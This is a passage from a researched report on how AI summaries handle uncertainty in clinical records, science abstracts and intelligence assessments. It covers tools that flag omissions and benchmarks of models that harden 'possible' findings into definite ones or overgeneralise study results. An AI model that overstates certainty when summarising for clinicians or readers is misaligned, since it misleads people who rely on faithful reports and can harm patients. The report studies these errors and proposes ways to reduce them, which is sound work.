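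CARE then has to decide how high the scores must be before it shows a sentence to a reviewer. For unsupported statements there is only one threshold, and CARE sets it by conformal risk control. Call a document bad if it contains an unsupported sentence that CARE fails to flag. With n labelled documents and a risk target of 15%, CARE flags as few sentences as it can while keeping

(bad documents + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

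With 99 calibration documents, up to 14 may be bad. The rule adds 1 to this count, as if the next, unseen document were bad. If that document comes from the same population as the others, its chance of being bad is at most 15%, averaged over the possible calibration sets.

CARE shows a source sentence as an omission only if it scores high enough on both importance and non-coverage, so it needs two thresholds. Setting them one after the other can lose too many omissions. Suppose an importance threshold keeps 90 of 100 omissions, which meets the target. If the model wrongly scores 20 of those 90 as covered by the summary, a coverage threshold then removes them, and 30% of the omissions are lost. When Bedi and colleagues added an uncalibrated coverage threshold in this way, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

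CARE therefore tests the thresholds in pairs, working through a grid of 441 pairs in an order fixed beforehand, starting with those that show the reviewer the most sentences. For each pair, it tests whether the labelled documents rule out an average loss above 15%, and it stops at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows the fewest sentences. The fixed order and the stopping rule keep it from searching the whole grid for a pair that did well by luck.

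The test needs at least 19 labelled documents, for the same reason that 300 discards allow only a limited conclusion. If CARE's true average loss were 15%, it could still miss nothing in 18 documents 5.4% of the time (0.85¹⁸), just above the test's 5% limit.

This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that CARE will miss an average of at most 15% of a document's omissions across future documents like the labelled ones.

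### What the guarantee leaves open

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of text at the 15% target.

| Source text | Sentences per document | Omissions shown to the reviewer | Source sentences shown | Documents with an omission not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 90% | 26% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 89% | 29% | 12% |
| Hospital notes | 115 | 90% | 62% | 63% |
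| Biomedical articles | 169 | 92% | 72% | 56% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 91% | 66% | 94% |

CARE met its target on all five, with an average loss of 2% to 10% per document. Documents without omissions count as zero, which lowers the average. CARE is clearly useful on short texts, but on the longest records it shows the reviewer about 236 of 359 sentences. A random two-thirds of the record would contain about two-thirds of the omissions, so finding 91% of them is a real improvement, but a doctor with that much to read might as well read the whole record.

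The last column shows how little can be learned about one patient from an average. CARE can find nine omissions in ten and still leave at least one hidden in almost every long record. The average also weights every omission equally, whether it is an allergy or a detail of family history. It can even meet the target when CARE fails completely for one group of patients. For example, if CARE missed 5% of omissions for nine patients in ten and all of them for the tenth, the average loss would be 14.5%, which is within the target.

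The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. To check them, two clinicians labelled 46 documents. On 15 conversations, CARE's average loss was 3% by GPT-5's labels, 7% by one clinician's and 21% by the other's. This sample is too small to establish the true figure, but it shows that the loss depends on who decides what is important. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same family, so they may also miss the same things. Like the two radars with one faulty clock, they would then agree too often and make the system look safer than it is. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would remove the dependence on GPT-5's.

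The instructions to the scoring model can rule out an important doubt before any threshold applies. One set that Bedi and colleagues tried for chest X-rays tells the model to rate "acquisition details" as not relevant. In the stroke case, the remark that the patient had moved during the scan is such a detail, and a model might well treat the blur as one too. Anyone who writes these instructions should include limits on what a test could detect among the items to rate as important.

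### Did CARE help the reviewers?

Three clinicians did 75 reviews, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They marked important content missing from the summary and then edited the summary. The share of omissions that either the clinician or CARE had marked was 79.0% with the flags and 50.4% without them. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

This measure counts a flag as a success even if the clinician ignored it. With CARE, the clinicians' own marks covered 60.3% of omissions, a smaller gain that could be due to chance. They marked only about half of the sentences that CARE had flagged. According to GPT-5's relabelling of the edited summaries, omissions fell by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinicians had seen flags. The study shows that CARE displayed more omissions, but not that it produced better summaries.

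The three clinicians were also co-authors, and the flags came from an earlier version of CARE. By GPT-5's labels, only 18% of the flags and 15% of the sentences the clinicians marked themselves were true omissions. The clinicians may have marked too many sentences, but a gap that large also suggests that their marks and GPT-5's labels reflected different standards for what counted as an omission.

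### Learning importance from past summaries

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR, a system that learns what is important from summaries clinicians have written. They took 5,000 hospital admissions with such summaries and used GPT-5-mini to label which sentences in the notes each summary reflected. They then trained a small model on most of these admissions to predict the labels. For a new AI summary, the small model picks the 100 source sentences that a clinician would be most likely to include. A language model checks whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR shows the reviewer any that are missing.

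The method checks at most 100 sentences, so the language-model cost stays about the same however long the record is. Checking a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

Two clinicians reviewed each system's top ten suggested omissions per summary for 25 summaries, without knowing which system had made them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of OmitEHR's ten suggestions, compared with 3.32 for a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. The clinicians often disagreed about what counts as an omission, and both confirmed an average of 2.84 of OmitEHR's suggestions and 0.68 of the other system's.

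OmitEHR also learns clinicians' habits from past summaries. If clinicians seldom mention that a scan was blurred, OmitEHR will learn to treat such remarks as unimportant and will tend not to check for them in new summaries.

The review measured how many of OmitEHR's suggestions were right. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions it missed, because clinicians would have had to read whole records, at about 580 sentences per admission. OmitEHR's 100 sentences included only about half of those that the clinicians' summaries reflected, partly because many records had more than 100 such sentences.

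Elusion sampling would take less work as a first step. A clinician could read 300 sentences drawn at random, across many admissions, from those that OmitEHR never checked, and compare them with the record and the summary. If none were an important omission, the rate of important omissions among unchecked sentences would probably be below 1%. Each admission has about 480 unchecked sentences, so a rate just under 1% would still mean an average of nearly five important omissions per admission. A hospital that wanted a tighter limit would need a larger sample.

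## Keeping tentative statements tentative in written summaries

A summary can include every important finding and still mislead by making one sound more certain than it was in the source. If a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" and this becomes "pneumonia" in the summary, a doctor who would have ordered another test may start treatment instead. Unlike an omission, this error, called hardening, leaves a sentence in the summary that someone can compare with the source.

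Summarising software has to pass on the doubts in the source and warn the reader when it may have misread something. "The radiologist thought pneumonia was possible" might call for another X-ray, while "The software could not determine whether this note refers to the left or the right lung" calls only for checking the note. A bare "possibly" could mean either, so a summary should make clear whether the uncertainty comes from the source or from the software's reading of it.

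### How often models harden clinical statements

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether language models keep the doubts expressed in medical records. The study drew on 1,200 hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. Software used lists of phrases to find 9,184 statements that pair a condition with wording about how certain the writer was, and sorted them into five levels of certainty.

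| Level | Typical wording | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 467 |
| Not asserted, only something to check | "rule out" | 706 |

Three models then rewrote each document both as a short summary for the next clinician and as a plain-language version for the patient. They wrote each version once with a basic prompt and once with a longer prompt that included an instruction not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. Each cell in this table gives the result without the instruction, then with it.

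| Model and task | Statements that reached the output | Of those, at their original level | Of those, now definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50% → 62% | 46% → 63% | 38% → 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55% → 68% | 43% → 63% | 42% → 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53% → 59% | 44% → 56% | 38% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47% → 48% | 39% → 46% | 43% → 37% |
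| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33% → 37% | 34% → 43% | 45% → 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 48% → 51% | 38% → 48% | 43% → 34% |

Without the instruction, 38% to 45% of the statements that reached the output became definite, and fewer than 3% became more tentative. The patient versions did worse than the summaries, even though their basic prompt asked the model to preserve the clinical meaning.

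These rates exclude statements missing from the output. Of all statements in the source, Gemini's summaries kept about 23% at their original level (50.0% × 45.6%), or 39% with the instruction (62.5% × 62.5%).

| What happened to 100 source statements in Gemini's summaries | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 | 38 |
| Kept at the original level | 23 | 39 |
| Made definite | 19 | 15 |
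| Changed in another way, or not in the published rates | 8 | 9 |

A summary has to leave things out, so 23% isn't a success rate. The 19 statements that became definite matter more, because the summary gives the reader no reason to doubt them. The instruction lowered that number only to 15. A smaller share of the tentative statements Gemini included became definite, but Gemini also included more of those statements.

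### How far to trust those rates

Two of the researchers checked 891 of the labels by hand and found 82% of them correct on average. A wrong label can make a faithful summary look like an error, or hide a real error. The phrase lists also conflict in places. For example, "concerning for" counts as probable in the paper's overview of the levels but as possible in its full list. Such conflicts could confuse neighbouring levels, but they wouldn't make a tentative statement look definite.

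A bigger problem is that 35% of the original statements were "certain absent". "No evidence of pneumonia" is already definite, so it can't become more so. Du and colleagues give one rate for all five levels together, so it's unclear how many of the "definite" results came from this group. If the software graded the output with the same phrase lists, "you don't have pneumonia" would contain none of the listed phrases. The software might then count it as a statement that had lost its wording about certainty, though its meaning hadn't changed.

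This could make a large difference. Suppose Gemini's summaries kept statements from every level equally often. If none of the 38% came from the "certain absent" group, 59% of the tentative statements that reached the summary became definite. If that whole group counted towards the 38%, only about 5% did. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but the published totals don't allow a narrower estimate.

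The benchmark can also penalise a summary for giving a document's final conclusion. When a document mentioned the same condition twice with different wording, the software prioritised the mention that added a level of certainty not yet in the document's set. If a note first listed pneumonia as possible and later ruled it out, a good summary would say it was ruled out, but the benchmark could mark that as changed if the software had selected the earlier mention.

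So the evidence that models tend to overstate certainty is stronger than the evidence for how much they do. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) also reports that most of the models tested made a text sound more certain when they rewrote it, and that this tendency grew with repeated paraphrasing of medical text.

### A test in which the doubt survived

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, got a very different result in November. They studied diagnostic overcall, their term for an AI-written note raising a diagnosis that the record doesn't support. In the records of 300 hospital admissions, one model reworded a passage and then added a diagnosis that a search had not found in the record, describing it as possible or not excluded. A second model, usually a version of Google's Gemma 4, read the whole record and wrote an account of the hospital stay.

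The planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of the main model's summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. None of these roughly 80 summaries presented the diagnosis as definite. Five other models repeated planted diagnoses at rates from 2.5% to 31.2%. At most 0.6% of the summaries in any condition, or one summary, stated a planted diagnosis as confirmed.

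Several differences in design could explain the gap between almost no hardening and about 40%.

The prompt is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. Liu and colleagues gave the model three examples of tentative wording and told it to hedge such findings "the same way". The longer prompt in *Possible or Definite?* only prohibited turning uncertain statements into definite ones. Even with that prohibition, 24% to 29% of the statements in clinicians' summaries were still definite, so a better prompt would need to have had a large effect to explain the difference by itself.

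Newer models are a weaker explanation. The November test included Llama 3.3, which is older than all three models in the June test, and it didn't make any of the planted diagnoses sound more certain either.

The grading also differed in November, when a language model judged whether each summary presented the diagnosis as confirmed, possible or absent. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the model on 22. There were no "certain absent" statements to inflate the count.

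The tentative diagnoses were also unusual. Each record had one, planted in a single passage and usually given its formal name. In real records, a "possible pneumonia" is often followed by antibiotics and more X-rays, which can lead a model to treat the diagnosis as settled.

The prompt and the grading seem to be the most likely causes. Researchers could separate their effects by running the November prompt on the June documents and asking clinicians to grade the results.

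The planted diagnoses could still cause harm even when the summaries kept the word "possible". The clinician judged 14 of the 24 to be overcalls and most of the others reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summaries, and five of those seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. A doctor who reads "possible pulmonary embolism" can't tell whether a colleague suspected it or software added it, unless the summary also gives the statement's source.

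### Why the usual quality scores miss hardening

Developers often grade summaries with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. In the June test, every combination of model, task and prompt scored between 82% and 86%. The instruction to preserve doubt raised the score of Gemini's summaries only from 84.7% to 86.5%, while the share of statements that kept their original level of certainty rose by 17 points.

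Liu and colleagues compared summaries of records with and without the planted diagnosis, using two measures of similar wording, including BERTScore, and three ratings by a language model. Only 2 of their 70 comparisons showed a difference, and both differences were small. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four differences.

Similarity scores average over a whole text, so they can barely change when a summary loses a hedge, which is often a single word. If a 200-word summary drops "possible" before "pneumonia", the rest can still match. A vendor's high similarity score is therefore not evidence that its product preserves uncertainty. Buyers should ask what share of the source's tentative statements became definite in the summary, with the source's definite statements counted separately.

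### Broader claims in science summaries

A summary can also overstate a finding by leaving out the limits on where it applies. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, without mentioning the dose, the 26 weeks or the comparison with a placebo.

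Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, stated it in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how much more often the summaries had one.

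| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for most models, though not for Claude. Many of the conclusions that were broader than the source's still contained "may" or "suggests", so software that only counts hedging words would have missed them.

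The researchers also compared models with the experts who summarise papers for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, which doesn't mean broad conclusions were nearly five times as likely. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply 68% for the models, a little over twice the share.

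Peters and Chin-Yee did not test whether the broader conclusions were wrong, and they point out that some generalisations are justified. People also make findings sound more certain than they are. Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, called these broader conclusions, which appeared in up to 73% of cases, "inaccurate conclusions".

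### When another model reads the summary

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested how condensing a text affects a language model's judgments. The model classified 74 Japanese medical videos as real or fake, reading either the full transcript or a shortened version. One author had labelled 64 of the videos fake and 10 real.

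| What the model read | Fake videos it called real (of 64) | Real videos it called fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Passages that a search tool retrieved | 14 | 3 |
| Extracted medical sentences | 9 | 4 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |

The summaries made the model miss half of the fakes, but they also made it more likely to call any video real. With the full transcripts, it had called 69 of the 74 videos fake. If fake and real videos count equally, its accuracy fell just four points, from 69% with full transcripts to 65% with summaries. With only 10 real videos, that difference could be chance.

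Hardening is only part of the explanation. The summaries contained fewer conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I feel that", but more formal ones, such as "it is considered that". They also used fewer words expressing certainty and more technical and institutional terms. Wake and colleagues suggest that these changes made the fake videos seem more coherent and authoritative. A speaker's rambling and guesswork help people judge how far to trust a claim, and a tidy summary removes them without changing the claim. The summariser was a small model from 2024, and a better one might keep more of these signs.

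### Do newer models do better?

The evidence on recent models is thin. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that summaries by newer GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models still differed significantly from human-written ones on faithfulness to the source, but faithfulness is a broader measure than hardening. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated sweeping, unquantified claims more favourably than laypeople did, and advises caution in using ChatGPT-5 to summarise science. The November test is more encouraging, but it covers only one kind of statement.

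Progress has not been steady either, since most of the newer models in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee overgeneralised more than the older ones. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so anyone who buys one of those would need to test it themselves.

### What might cause hardening

Models may overstate findings because they learn from text whose writers often drop hedges for simplicity or claim more than their data show. Human feedback may also contribute, since training will reward answers that sound confident and widely useful if raters prefer them. Both explanations are plausible, but none of these studies tested them by changing a model's training. Claude models stayed close to the source in the science summaries, so if these pressures do matter, developers can evidently offset them.

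There is better evidence that models often detect a doubt and still leave it out. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 500 short excerpts and asked how certain each writer was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. That may be close to the best possible score, since only about 82% of the labels were right. It did worst on "possible", which it often confused with the adjacent levels. But when summarising, the same model made many statements sound more certain than they were in the source. This suggests that keeping doubts gets too low a priority when a summary must also be brief and fluent, which a more specific request might partly correct.

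### Instructions that name the doubt

Specific instructions helped in all six comparisons in *Possible or Definite?*, raising the share of statements that kept their original level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points. In the study of science summaries, a general warning against inaccuracies mostly backfired. The two studies measured different things, so their results can't be compared directly, but they are a good reason to tell the model exactly what to preserve. A suitable instruction would be "Keep the source's own words of doubt for every finding, such as 'possible' or 'cannot be excluded', along with any limits on the patients, the period or the quality of the test."

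Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend reporting results in the past tense and setting the model's temperature (how random its wording is) to zero. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. But this setting does not fully prevent the problem, because the three models in *Possible or Definite?* also ran at zero and still made many tentative statements sound more certain.

### A table of claims with their original wording

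Before writing the summary, software could copy each finding into a table, together with the exact words that qualify it. For the stroke patient, the table might look like this.

| Finding | The source's own words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the skull | "No bleeding visible; back of skull too blurred to judge" | Scan report, 02:10 |
| Clot | "Suggests a clot" | Referral |

The summary can then take its qualifying words from the table, and a reader who doubts a sentence can check it against a single row. Copying the original wording can't make a statement sound more certain, but relevant statements can still be left out. When Wake and colleagues had a model extract medical sentences word for word from the transcripts, the rate of hedging barely changed, but the model found only 23% of the relevant sentences in the eight videos they checked.

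Deciding which words express doubt takes care. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, found that the most common hedge in a set of chest X-ray reports was "or", as in "fluid or infection". The phrase lists behind *Possible or Definite?* leave it out. Context also matters, since "probably pneumonia given patient history" may express a different degree of certainty from "probably pneumonia".

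In one radiology study, four language models compared sentences two at a time. The results were used to rank 42 hedging phrases, and the ranking was used to give each tentative finding a probability. Six doctors agreed with the ranking on an average of 78% of the pairs they judged, with individual doctors ranging from 66% to 86%. The ranking is useful for spotting a summary that has replaced a weak phrase with a stronger one. The probabilities need more caution, because nobody has compared them with how often the patients had the condition. A table that includes them should also include the radiologist's words.

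### Checking the finished summary

A second model can compare the summary with the source. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for this purpose, including whether the summary states a tentative claim as definite, drops words like "may" or "suggests", or presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

Such a check should work better than the search for omissions, since the judges Fox and colleagues tested were much better at catching added or altered statements. Those changes weren't specifically to certainty, though, and Gemini's trouble with "possible" suggests small shifts will be hard to catch. A buyer could test the checker by deleting hedges from sound summaries and counting how many deletions it finds. The test should also include untouched summaries, to count false alarms.

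Developers could also train models to keep expressions of doubt in summaries, and Du and colleagues suggest using their benchmark for this. But nearly a fifth of the benchmark's labels are wrong, so a model trained on it might learn to reproduce the listed phrases without preserving their meaning. Clinicians would need to correct the labels before the benchmark is used for training.

### The risk of too much hedging

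A summary that called everything "possible" would never make a tentative statement sound certain, but it would be useless. It would have no resolution, meaning that, like a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning, it wouldn't distinguish more likely cases from less likely ones. It could also delay treatment for a patient whose diagnosis was certain.

The instruction in *Possible or Definite?* didn't noticeably increase over-hedging, which stayed at or below 2%. But the benchmark has no level for conditions that are definitely present, so it wouldn't count the error if a summary turned a confirmed pneumonia into a possible one. A fair test needs to include definitely present, definitely absent and tentative findings.

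Models can also give vague caveats in place of useful ones, which sound cautious but don't tell the reader what is in doubt. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, asked four models how well ten cancer drugs worked. FDA reviewers had recorded 38 specific uncertainties in the trials behind these drugs, such as doubts about whether the results apply to other patients. The models mentioned 5% to 11% of them. When asked directly about uncertainty, they mentioned 13% to 21%, and most of the models gave similar, general caveats for every drug. The models were answering from memory rather than summarising the FDA's documents, so the study doesn't measure hardening.

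### Do a model's hedges match its own confidence?

Besides preserving the uncertainty in a source, a summary's wording should show where the model's interpretation of that source is uncertain.

To test this, researchers need a measure of the model's confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had each model answer the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers supported each statement in the original one. Another model rated how decisive each statement sounded, from 0 to 1. For an answer with N statements,

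Faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model's answer gives the dose as 50 mg without hedging (decisiveness 1), but only 12 of 20 repeated answers agree (confidence 0.6). The answer also gives the next visit as "possibly in March" (decisiveness 0.5), and 10 of the 20 agree (confidence 0.5). The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

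The 16 models in the study mostly could not match their wording to their confidence. Prompts that asked them to reflect on how sure they were improved this match by up to 61%. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prompts also make models less accurate.

Their alternative is to train the model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, rewarding it when the scores match how much its repeated answers agree. Among answers whose scores match well, training favours those where the model also correctly predicted how well they would match. A separate step then turns the scores into words. The method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning and maintained the models' accuracy.

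A summary can faithfully reflect a model's confidence and still be wrong. If a model misreads a handwritten dose the same way 20 times, its confidence is 1, and a perfectly faithful summary would state the wrong dose without a hedge. Someone has to check the model's statements against the source to find out how often they are true.

A reader who learned how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "likely" on one kind of task would judge its confidence less accurately on another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They calculated a model's average confidence behind each phrase on one set, then used that average to predict the model's confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other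 sets.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its confidence was nearly the same whichever phrase it used, so readers could learn little from the phrasing.

Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the researchers left out unhedged statements. So it is reasonable to treat a model's hedge as a reason to check the source, but not to read much into its choice between "likely" and "possibly".

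### Putting a known probability into words

Even when another program supplies the probability, a language model may describe it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, by giving them simulated predictions and asking them to choose from seven phrases for likelihood and seven for certainty. The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again. But their choices did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, so a higher risk could get a weaker phrase. They did worse on certainty than on likelihood, and supplying the key statistics directly did not solve the problem.

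The certainty test was harsher than it looks. Even its least certain predictions had a typical spread of only about 7 percentage points either way, and its most certain had a spread of about 2 or less. A sensible reader might call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that left phrases unused. Most of the nine models were also small.

The result on likelihood is harder to explain away, but the problem is easy to fix. Ordinary software can print the number or look up the matching phrase in a fixed table, which always keeps the phrases in the right order. Intelligence agencies have official vocabularies like this.

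### Disagreement between repeated summaries

A model can produce quite different summaries of the same document, and the reader normally sees only one. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had three small models summarise each document 100 times. They scored every summary with BERTScore and with AlignScore, which estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the source supports the summary's facts. On one news article, the BERTScores for Google's Gemma 3 were all within 0.09 of each other, so the summaries would have looked nearly interchangeable on that measure alone. Their AlignScores ranged over almost the whole scale, though some of that spread may come from errors in AlignScore itself.

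Software could use this variation by writing five summaries and comparing them statement by statement. If three have "possible pneumonia" and two have "pneumonia", the software could show the original sentence or defer to a person. The temperature has to be above zero, because at zero the five summaries would be almost identical.

Agreement between the summaries is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. All five come from the same model, so they tend to contain the same errors. If the model tends to drop the word "possible", all five may read "pneumonia" where the radiologist's report has "possible pneumonia", and only a comparison with that report would reveal the mistake.

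## Writing intelligence assessments for readers who do not see the evidence

A minister who reads an intelligence assessment usually can't see the informants' reports, intercepted messages or satellite images behind it, whereas a doctor who doubts a summary can open the radiologist's report. The assessment's writers therefore have to tell the minister how reliable that evidence is. Intelligence agencies have worked for decades on how to express doubt, and they now also have to decide what to tell readers about evidence that AI has processed.

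### Why one word is not enough

Suppose analysts write two assessments that a factory is "likely" to be making missile engines, and mean 70% in both. The first depends on an engineer who fled the country. The analysts would put the chance at 90% if he is honest and 20% if he is lying. They put the chance that he is honest at 5/7, which gives 5/7 × 90% + 2/7 × 20% = 70%. The second draws on a dozen unconnected sources, and losing any one of them would move the figure by only a few points.

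A minister who had to act today would treat the two assessments alike, but a minister who could wait a month would have someone check the engineer first. No single check would help as much in the second case.

Analysts can state likelihood and analytic confidence separately. Confidence can also indicate how easily a judgement might change, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

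Merging likelihood and confidence misleads readers. If an analyst writes "possible" because the engineer is an unproven source, readers will think the engines are less likely than the analyst does. Even stating both in one sentence can confuse readers. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" might mean that the evidence is thin or that the analysts don't expect an attack.

### From Sherman Kent to today's scales

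In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, soon became chairman of the US Board of National Estimates. In his 1964 CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording and found that they had understood it differently, with odds ranging from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

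Kent proposed tying each phrase to a range, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency went further and experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a later CIA article. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the current American scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British scale is the Probability Yardstick.

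| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

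The American and British probability scales don't quite match. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so someone who reads both countries' reports could see a disagreement where there is none. The British scale also has no term for exactly 50%.

Under Directive 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The 2007 version of the directive did not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University reports that agencies have used them inconsistently. The current version lists factors that confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but does not define "high" or "low".

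British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after assessing the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They add a statement of what remains uncertain, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence. This statement is more useful than the rating because "moderate" could reflect either an untested informant or a fast-moving crisis, and checking the informant would raise confidence only in the first case.

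The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also expect analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets British standards.)

### Words or numbers?

A scale can't help readers who don't know it or don't follow it. Barclay and colleagues asked 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, what percentage they would attach to various phrases (*Handbook for Decision Analysis*, 1977). The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others. Ho, Budescu and colleagues warn that the language of uncertainty can itself cause confusion (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2015).

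The obvious remedy is to print a number or range beside the word every time. The British guidance recommends words alone because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and "55%" might look more precise than it is. Writers can address this risk by explaining in a confidence statement how rough the figure is. The word "likely" is no more precise, and each reader has to guess what probability it means. Even a reader who knows the American scale can't tell whether the probability of a "likely" event is above or below a 70% cut-off.

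There is also evidence that forecasters' finer distinctions carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded more than 800,000 geopolitical forecasts to the broad bands that such phrases represent, and found that this made them less accurate. The forecasters were answering well-defined questions in a tournament, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller for the vaguer questions that ministers ask.

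In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues for the opposite change, replacing Directive 203's seven probability bands with four. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments this analyst wrote or edited used the directive's framework. One person's experience can't show how common the neglect is, but if it is widespread, a simpler scale that analysts use would be better than a finer one they ignore. Printing a numerical range beside the probability word would help with either scale.

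### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, as Congress debated war, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, shows that these judgements were wrong. The agencies used no modern AI, so the case shows how much uncertainty people can lose when they assess evidence without it.

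The key judgements at the front of the prewar estimate of Iraq's weapons left out some of the uncertainty expressed in the body. One key judgement was that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) includes a later interview in which a CIA analyst said that a caveat from the body belonged in that sentence. A State Department analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the key judgements.

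More doubts disappeared when officials prepared a public version.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical agents | "We assess that" Iraq has restarted | Iraq has restarted |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for nuclear work | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
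| Small drones | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |

Officials told the committee that they kept agencies' disagreements out of public papers to avoid giving Iraq a believable cover story. That might justify leaving out the Energy Department's name, but not deleting "we assess".

Even the classified wording on the tubes was misleading. It attributed the nuclear explanation to "most agencies", but two of those agencies collect intelligence and don't analyse all the sources. The four that do analyse all the sources were evenly split, and the Energy Department, which had the nuclear experts, was one of the two that doubted the explanation.

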